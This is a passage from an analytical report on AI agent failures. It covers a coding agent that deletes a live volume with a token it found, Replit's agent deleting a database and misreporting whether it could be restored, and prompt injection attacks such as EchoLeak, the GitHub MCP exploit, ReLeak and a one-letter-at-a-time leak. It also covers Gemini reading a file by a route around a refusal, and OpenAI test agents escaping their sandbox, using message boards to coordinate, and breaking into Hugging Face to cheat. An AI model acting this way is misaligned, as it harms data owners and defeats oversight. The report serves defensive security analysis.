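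1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing.
2. The agent ran into a problem with mismatched credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
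4. It used the token to send a deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface (API).
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's live data.

The deletion took place on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane wrote in a post that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Leib (2026) dates the post to April 25 in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The AI Incident Database also gives April 24 on its *Railway API* page.

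Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. PocketOS restarted from that copy and began rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes an update from Crane confirming this, and Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

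According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A reply in the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* says that PocketOS's recovery used a snapshot, and that an accidental deletion inside a database is a very different situation. PocketOS might therefore have had more trouble recovering its data if the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place.

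Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes differ in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on which operations they allow. A token limited to the live environment might therefore still have been able to delete the live volume.

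The anti-pattern was fairly clearly present. The agent could read the file containing the token because it had its user's access to the computer, which is ambient authority. It then had to include the token in its request to Railway, so the fault at Railway's end was a lack of least privilege rather than ambient authority. The agent was not a confused deputy in Siu's sense, because its user, Crane, had permission to delete the volume, and a check on Crane's permissions would have approved the request.

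Crane says PocketOS did not know what the token could do, but a reviewer could have found out beforehand by listing every stored token and checking what it permitted. Railway was better placed to notice the problem, since its dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours while its API carried it out immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation concerns permission checks, but the same reasoning applies to other safeguards, which do little good if one interface lacks them.

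Whether removing the flaw would have prevented the loss depends on the change.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A token limited to managing domains | Railway would have refused the request. |
| A token limited to the staging environment | Railway would have refused the request, but Crane could not have used the token for live domains. |
| A prompt to type the volume's name | The agent could probably have typed it. |
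| Approval by a person through another channel | The request would have waited, and the person might have noticed the mistake. |
| A 48-hour delay before final deletion | PocketOS could have reversed the deletion. |

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent that can run commands could still find an old token and bypass the server, as this one did.

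### Replit and Binance

An earlier accident happened in July 2025, while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent did not have to search for a token to do this. It also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but the restore worked.

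The application used the same database for development and live data, so an agent doing development work could change live data. This anti-pattern was easy to see in advance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. That would have prevented this deletion, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving false advice about recovery. An agent that has to update a live database would also still need some access to it. As at PocketOS, the user owned the data, so limiting the agent to the user's permissions would have made no difference.

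Attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance published an incident report on November 3, and two news accounts of it report that the attackers used an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*; Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*).

According to Constantin, the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used the engineer's computer and the AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes, they took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets.

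Binance's case is much weaker evidence about agents. Neither account explains what the AI tool was, what permissions it had or how it helped. If the tool could access the developers' systems and the engineer could not, the problem was the same as in the salary example, on a far larger scale. If the engineer already had that access, the tool may only have saved the attackers time. The accounts therefore don't show whether a reviewer could have spotted a flaw in the tool, or whether removing it would have stopped the theft. A strict limit on how much the approval service could send in a few minutes might have reduced the loss whether or not the attackers used AI.

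### Was the search for a token the real failure?

A proponent of the behavioural view could argue that the analysis of PocketOS wrongly focuses on the token instead of the agent's decision to misuse it. The token did no reported harm until an agent decided to use it for another purpose. If a contractor ran into a login problem, searched a client's files for another password and used it to delete a disk, few people would blame only the password. Narrowing the token's permissions would not make the agent less willing to misuse credentials it finds.

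This is a strong objection, but the evidence about what the agent was trying to do is limited. Crane says the agent "went looking" for a token, while Abdelwahab says only that it found one. Neither published a full log. Crane did publish the agent's explanation, in which it admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. It listed four ways it had broken its principles, and using a token meant for domains was not one of them. A model writes such an explanation afterward, in response to a question, so it may not describe what led to the action.

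The written rules were also less clear than Crane suggests. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is far more destructive, but it isn't a git command. Still, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or given it the token for that purpose. It therefore used the token in a way its operators had not allowed, which makes this an alignment-relevant failure.

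The agent made two errors. It used a credential nobody had given it for the task, and it wrongly assumed the volume belonged only to staging. If that assumption had been correct, the agent would have deleted some test data and Crane would probably never have written about it, but the misuse of the token would have been just as serious a sign of how the agent behaves. The damage depended on the mistaken assumption and on how much the token allowed the agent to do.

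Nothing blocked the agent's request, so the incident doesn't show what the agent would have done if Railway had refused it. It might have reported the problem to Crane or searched for another token. Researchers could test this by running the same agent many times in copies of the PocketOS environment, with a token that can manage only domains. If the agent usually stopped and asked for help, narrower tokens would prevent most such accidents. But if it usually kept searching, PocketOS would have to find and restrict every credential the agent could reach, because one overlooked token could cause the same loss.

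## Prompt injection cases and the mixing of instructions with data

In a prompt injection, an agent receives instructions from someone who has no right to give them. This differs from the PocketOS case, where nobody told the agent to use the token it found. Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read all share one context, and the model has to infer from the text which of these to follow.

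### Why databases have a fix and models do not

Programmers had already seen this problem in databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box where customers look up an order by surname. A badly written program inserts whatever they type into a command in SQL, the usual language for databases, and sends the result as a single piece of text. If the typed text contains the punctuation that ends a name in SQL, the database treats what follows as part of the command, so a visitor can make it list every customer.

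A parameterized query keeps the command and the surname apart:

1. The program sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs.
2. The database works out the structure of the command.
3. The program sends the surname separately.
4. The database searches for that surname. It has already fixed the structure, so nothing in the surname can change it.

According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

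A language model has no equivalent of the second step, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can put tags around an email, or train the model to ignore commands inside the tags. But the tags are tokens too, and ignoring the commands inside them is a learned tendency that a cleverly worded email may overcome.

Separating instructions from data is also easier in a database, because a surname never needs to act as a command, whereas the data an agent reads sometimes does. A user might ask an agent to work through a to-do list in a file, and one item might be to delete an old document. The same instruction on a stranger's web page would be an attack, but a filter that blocked every instruction found in data would block both. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if its source has no authority to give it and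 the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

The mixing of instructions and data does not fit the definition of an anti-pattern well, because the definition requires a known better alternative and nobody has one inside the model. Alternatives do exist in the surrounding system, where a developer decides which private data, tools and untrusted text can appear in the same context, and a reviewer can inspect that decision.

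Prompt injections can come from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud company had been sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way for an outsider to steal that information by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the method. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything.

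1. The attacker emails an employee. The text covers many common workplace topics, so that Copilot is likely to retrieve it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot puts the email into the model's context along with internal material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing an image, with sensitive information in the image's web address.
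4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends a request to that address.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which passes it on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards along this route. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included the Teams service, which would fetch any address it received. The Teams service was therefore also a confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of an outsider.

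Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, the month before its finders published their work, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

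A reviewer could have seen the anti-pattern beforehand, since an outsider's email and confidential files shared one context. Researchers had been reporting similar leaks from chat products since 2023, including one from a Microsoft Copilot product in August 2024. The exact route was much harder to foresee. The people who found it discovered the Teams service only after searching the approved sites and trying another Microsoft service that needed the victim's cooperation.

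Keeping outside email separate from internal files would have stopped the leak, but it would also have stopped Copilot from comparing a supplier's email with the company's draft contract, which is the kind of work people buy it for. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging external content and telling the model never to execute commands inside the tags. This restricts Copilot less but gives weaker protection, for the reason already given.

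### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub also provides an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and propose changes. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how to use the server to steal private data:

1. The attacker files an issue containing instructions on the victim's public repository.
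2. The victim asks an agent to look at the open issues there.
3. The agent reads the planted issue and follows it into the victim's private repositories.
4. The agent copies what it finds into a pull request, which is a proposed change, on the public repository. Anyone can read it.

In a test on demonstration accounts, an agent running the newly released Claude 4 Opus revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub's server code contained no bug. Every call did what the server's designers intended, using permissions the user had.

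Among these cases, this one is the best evidence that a reviewer can see the flaw in advance, because Invariant's automated analyser found the path by examining how data could flow between tools. However, Invariant was promoting the analyser and did not report how many harmless setups it also flags.

Invariant's remedy is to limit an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares each call with earlier ones and blocks any that names a different repository. It would have stopped this leak, and it's simple enough to check. But it would also block an agent from copying a function from one public project to another, even though no private data would be at risk.

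GitHub (2025) later began scanning for passwords, tokens and other secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. This blocks a common kind of theft, but it would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, which leaked a salary rather than a credential.

### A leak one letter at a time

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can open web pages and remember facts from past conversations. Anthropic knew that instructions on a hostile page might get Claude to leak those facts by visiting a web address that contained them, so it limited the page-opening tool to addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in search results. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that the tool would also open links from pages it had already opened (Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

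Paul built a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet and gave Claude a reason to spell out the user's name by following the links. Each visit revealed one letter, or about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name took ten visits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

No single visit broke the rule. A check on each call would have had to detect that the choice of link depended on private information, which the address doesn't show.

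Anthropic says it had already found the flaw internally before the report, but the flaw was still open when Paul tried it. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. That should block this route, but Claude can no longer click from one page to the next, as a person doing research would.

### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes an attack path that starts as EchoLeak did, with an outsider's email that stays in the inbox until an ordinary request causes Copilot to retrieve it. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that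 blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed.

Microsoft fixed the three paths between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made."

Other researchers had found leaks in Microsoft's Copilot products earlier in the year. In May, they showed that Copilot Cowork could email its user a message whose images leaked links to files. In the SearchLeak case in June, Copilot treated a search query as an instruction, searched internal content and sent the results out through Bing (Clubic, *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d’exfiltration*, 2026). The exposed data included emails and one-time login codes (Okemwa, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, 2026). In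 August, the security company Varonis described CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted false memories (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

After EchoLeak, a reviewer who noticed that Copilot still put outside email and internal files into one context could have correctly predicted another leak. Few anti-patterns in agent software have passed even this simple test. The prediction would have been vague, though, without a date or route, and researchers look much harder for flaws in Microsoft products than in most agents.

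Each repair blocked one route for getting data out, but the email and the files still shared a context, so the next team only had to find another route.

### Two checks for a design diagram

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces these cases to three conditions that together let an agent leak private data: access to the data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises removing one of the three, since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

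Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems.

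Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changing state. The Rule of Two therefore covers a planted support ticket that makes an agent delete the shop's customer table, and an email that makes an agent redirect a merchant's income. The trifecta covers neither attack because no data leaves the company.

A reviewer could apply either check by tracing the arrows on a system diagram from outside text to private data and then back out of the system.

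| Case | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out | Safeguard on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | Emails, files and chats | Image request through Teams | Link filter and approved image sites |
| GitHub | An issue on a public repository | Private repositories | Public pull request | User approves each call by default |
| Claude's web tool | A web page | Memories of past chats | Choice of links | Rule about which addresses it may open |
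| ReLeak | An outsider's email | Emails, files and chats | Image address, file link or code | Sandbox meant to block outbound traffic |

Both checks flag all four cases, but this result is nearly guaranteed by definition. An outsider can use planted text to steal private data only if the agent reads the text, has the data and can send it somewhere, so the checks will flag every case in any sample of such thefts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) similarly traces four attacks from ten days in July 2026 to one flaw.

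As the last column of the table shows, the vendor had tried to stop data from leaving in three of the cases, which makes the checks harder to apply in practice. On paper, Copilot had only properties A and B, since it could not send email and could show its answers only to the employee. In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call unless the user had turned this off, so it would have satisfied Meta's requirement for supervision. A reviewer who trusted the documented safeguards might therefore have passed most of these systems. The checks work only if the reviewer counts a filtered channel as a way for data to leave.

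Human approval is a particularly doubtful safeguard. In an Anthropic test included in Willison's collection, 1,053 paid participants used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it.

Both checks would also flag many agents that have never leaked anything. Meta's own example, an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the inbox and sends replies, has all three properties, as does almost any useful email assistant. A travel assistant that searches the web, has access to the customer's details and makes bookings also has them, as does a coding agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and publishes its fixes. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools.

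The flagged systems are vulnerable, but most may never meet an attacker, and the check doesn't show which ones will. It is more useful for clearing systems. If a diagram truly lacks one of the three ingredients, this kind of theft cannot happen, and the reviewer can move on to other risks. Meta lists some of those, including agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges. The botched data transfer falls into that group. It involved no untrusted text, so the agent that deleted the table would have passed the Rule of Two.

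### Closing the exits

Willison thinks the easiest way to prevent data theft without making an agent much less useful is to remove its ability to send data out. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is not for everyone because it sacrifices some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

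Vendors more often keep a list of approved sites, and these lists have failed repeatedly. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers at PromptArmor planted instructions that included their own Anthropic access key, and the agent uploaded the victim's files to their account. Salesforce's list contained a domain whose registration had expired, which allowed researchers to buy it. These lists, like the one that allowed the Teams service in EchoLeak, were flawed because they restricted which machines could receive data but not which people could read it.

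Where the software checks for attacks also matters. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the request carrying the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network could have missed it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

### Separating control from data

Luca Beurer-Kellner, a co-author of the GitHub report, and colleagues take a different approach in six design patterns from 2025. As Dao and colleagues summarize the reasoning, a general-purpose agent is very unlikely to be reliable against injection, so developers should limit what each agent can do and isolate untrusted data from the agent's control flow (the order of its actions and the choice of what to do next).

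The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. As Hegelich and colleagues describe it, CaMeL takes the control flow from the trusted request and attaches capabilities to data, which policies check when a tool runs. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to pay the invoice that the printer emailed yesterday. A design like this would work as follows:

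1. A model that sees only the owner's request writes a short program: find the email, read the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A model without any tools reads the email and returns those two values.
3. The software runs the program and records that both values came from an email.
4. Before the payment, a policy checks whether an account number from an email is acceptable. If not, the owner has to confirm it.

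This design is the closest agents have come to a parameterized query. The program is fixed before the email arrives, and the email can only supply values for it. If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the agent won't forward it, because the program has no step for forwarding.

An attacker can still put a false account number in the gap, so the fourth step is necessary. The problem is harder when the owner says, "Do whatever the printer needs," because the right actions then depend on the email and the model can't write the program in advance. The separation works best for tasks that people can specify beforehand, but agents are attractive partly because people don't want to specify everything. Willison adds that such designs help developers but not users who connect tools from different sources themselves.

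Designers have to weigh the security gain against the tasks an agent no longer completes. AgentCap, which limits where a payee's name can come from, reduced the task completion rate by only a few percentage points, but its developers had prepared a policy for each type of application.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control leaves the agent free to choose its next step but limits where data may go afterwards. Hegelich and colleagues give each session and file a label ℓ = (τ, σ). τ is how far to trust the data's origin, on a scale from Trusted through Sanitized and Derived to Untrusted, and σ is either Public or Sensitive. When an agent combines data, the result takes the lower trust level and the higher sensitivity. For example, combining (Trusted, Sensitive) with (Untrusted, Public) gives (Untrusted, Sensitive).

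The permitted actions depend on the label:

- An agent whose session is Untrusted may only inspect local files.
- After a fixed summarizing step, the session becomes Derived. The agent may then edit code and run tests without network access.
- If the session is Sensitive, the agent may not use the network or run arbitrary commands, whatever the data's origin.

Files carry labels too. If one agent reads a password and writes it into a shared file of notes, any agent that opens the notes also becomes Sensitive. In the GitHub case, the agent would have become Sensitive on reading a private repository, and the software would have blocked it from creating the public pull request, however the planted issue was worded.

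If the same rule applied to Claude's web tool, a session that loads Claude's memories would lose access to the web, because the memories are private. The user would have to browse without them, or somebody would have to decide which memories are harmless enough to leak.

Software can assign the Sanitized label after removing deceptive characters or decoding disguised commands, but an instruction in plain English contains neither and would survive the cleaning. The ban on sending out Sensitive data would still hold, though the planted text could influence anything the agent does with public data, including the code it writes.

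### Hegelich's comparison

Hegelich and colleagues tested their system against simpler defences. The first test used 132 attacking tool calls and 120 harmless ones from software work.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
| Small language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142.3 ms |
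| Their fixed rules, before changes | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Their fixed rules, after five additions | 100% | 0% | 0.03 ms |

The third row is the fairer measure of Hegelich and colleagues' system. They wrote the five additional rules after seeing which attacks had got through, so the 100% in the last row is mainly evidence that they closed those gaps. The judge had only 4 billion parameters and a simple prompt, and they acknowledge that a frontier model would refuse harmless work much less often.

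The second test used the team's 12 five-step attacks and 12 harmless sequences of the same length. It compared a stateless policy, which keeps no record of earlier calls, with two ways of tracking data.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless policy fitted to the tasks | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Simple lock after any untrusted or sensitive input | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
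| Two-part labels with a record of files | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The simple lock shows why crude tracking is impractical. Once an agent had read anything from outside, the lock stopped it from editing code or running tests, and 10 of the 12 harmless tasks began with an outside bug report, comment or log. The two-part labels avoided this problem by letting the agent continue offline.

Only two of the four attacks that the stateless policy missed support the case for tracking where data came from. One hid a secret in a shared file for another agent to send out, and the other used a planted issue to lead the agent to a permitted command. The remaining two were an archive that wrote files outside its folder and a program disguised as an ordinary file. Catching those requires inspecting file contents, which a stateless policy could also do.

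With 12 sequences of each kind, the results are also imprecise. A defence that stopped only about three-quarters of such attacks could stop all 12 by luck, and one that blocked a quarter of harmless work could let all 12 harmless sequences through. The team that built the system also wrote the tests. These fed prepared calls to the defences, so no attacker could adapt to a refusal and no agent had to finish a real job. The comparison is good evidence that memory of earlier steps can help a defence without stopping the agent from working, but it doesn't show how often that will happen in practice.

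### How much the model matters

The four leaks fit the structural view well because the flaw in each was a combination of permissions that were reasonable on their own. Vendors closed three of the leaks by changing the software around the model, and Invariant's proposed fix for the GitHub leak also does not change the model. Invariant's demonstration succeeded against one of the best-trained models of its time.

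The strongest contrary evidence comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, which uses an automatic check instead of constantly asking the user for approval. Across 72 injection scenarios, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But if repeats of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%, because there were only 72 scenarios.

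A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try often. If a defence stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Willison would also like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch an instruction to install a malicious package when the installation looks like a normal part of running a project's tests.

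More training is not a dependable defense either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Still, Mellafe Zuvic's threefold difference between cheap and flagship models and the result for auto mode suggest that the choice of model and its checks can greatly reduce successful attacks. A reviewer who considered only structure would overestimate the risk of some systems.

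The novelty view is partly right about prompt injection. Mixing instructions with data is a flaw as old as SQL injection, but the standard fix for SQL injection does not work for models. Limiting permissions and labeling data partly work, and both were already in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper.

Prompt injection cases provide the least evidence about the behavioural view, because the harmful goal comes from an outsider and not from training, but one case is relevant to it. In November 2025, PromptArmor planted instructions to collect the user's credentials on a web page that Google's coding tool Antigravity would read. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open the file that held the credentials. The model, Gemini, then wrote in its reasoning that a command-line tool might not have the same restriction, and used that to read the file. Complete mediation would have stopped this,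 because the restriction covered only some routes to the file. But the planted instructions that PromptArmor published did not include a way around a refusal, so the workaround came from the model.

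## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They worked around a long series of restrictions to do this, whereas the model in Antigravity worked around one blocked file. No outsider had given them the idea, so the failure is relevant to alignment. It is also the best documented case of its kind so far, with published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent investigators.

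The incident is a rare test of the structural and behavioural views, because OpenAI repaired part of the flawed design in early July and then resumed the same kind of evaluation. The agents regained internet access within two days.

### One shared service

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block hacking in its public products. Two models took part in the incident, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

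Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment for running programs. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but they often needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory downloaded packages and passed them on, so the agents never had to connect to the internet themselves. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

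The design looked reasonable. OpenAI explains that it let agents install what they needed while reducing direct access to the outside and making the system more reliable. But it had three structural flaws:

- Agents could write to the service as well as read from it, so they could leave things there for one another.
- Many workloads shared one credential, so any extra power that one agent found in that account was available to all of them.
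- Every agent could reach the service and the service could reach the internet, which gave the agents an indirect route out.

The indirect route made Artifactory a confused deputy. The agents had no permission to use the internet, but Artifactory did, and they found ways to make it use the internet for them. In EchoLeak and the GitHub case, the deputy was an agent following a stranger's instructions, whereas here it was an ordinary program that the agents directed.

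Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure, a kind that security engineers have dealt with for more than 30 years. Modern web browsers, for example, have further defences behind their sandbox because their designers assume an attacker will eventually break it. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make that assumption, even though it was testing models trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

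### Notes for other agents

The problem began during training on May 8, two months before the break-in. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, and in the process left a file of its own in the service.

Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 13, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using the service as a message board. The shared credential allowed agents to write to the service, so they did not need to hack it.

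On May 26, agents used a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another weakness to turn the shared credential into administrator access. Over the following week, they installed their own programs in the service. Late on July 4, their activity crashed the service.

### What staff knew before July

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

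After the crash a week later, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and they took it offline. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the board, the internet access and the takeover of the service before the attack on Hugging Face began, though perhaps no one person knew about all three. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public summary that they "should have".

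OpenAI also blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Although the combination may well be rare, all three had appeared in OpenAI's own systems by mid-May, when an agent with an impossible task left the first note.

### Back on the internet in two days

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on July 6. It had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes it knew the agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of requests they could send. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached a public website. That afternoon, one of them started a new message board by writing messages as folder names, which did not require a login.

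The board grew quickly. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these experiments used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack, which went as follows:

1. On July 9, agents took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and found another way through Artifactory to the internet. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base.
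2. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
3. On July 11, agents uploaded specially prepared datasets to Hugging Face. When its servers processed them, the servers revealed their own credentials and later ran the agents' commands.
4. By July 12, agents had spread to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system. Getting there from a single server took less than 13 hours.
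5. On July 13, agents copied private source code before Hugging Face's security team cut off their access.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of them took place on Saturday, July 11.

The agents took much less than they could have reached. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI says the agents also ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

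At that point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts, and the same day agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack and had already replaced two of the credentials.

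### Hugging Face's connector account

Hugging Face confirmed a serious structural flaw in its own systems in the technical timeline it published on July 27. A shared account for the connector service that linked its internal clusters belonged to the group with the highest administrator rights. noze reports that this was a mistake in setting up the account. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, Hugging Face said the account gave the agents administrator control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI also describes this step, saying that an agent used a connector credential around midnight on July 11.

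This plainly violated least privilege, and there were other violations. Accounts for managing storage could create new containers anywhere in a cluster. One stored object held 136 keys, including one for the company's private network.

noze argues that excessive permissions, more than faulty code, turned the intrusion into a serious incident. That is probably right about how far the agents spread, but it doesn't explain how they got in. They had taken full control of one server almost three hours before they used the connector. Both companies' systems also had vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. SANS Internet Storm Center called the techniques mundane, which fits the connector better than it fits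 these.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools also raised alerts during the attack, but the company gave them too little priority and did not connect them in time. OpenAI had much the same problem in June, except that its staff had already traced the activity to its source.

### Tasks that no model had solved

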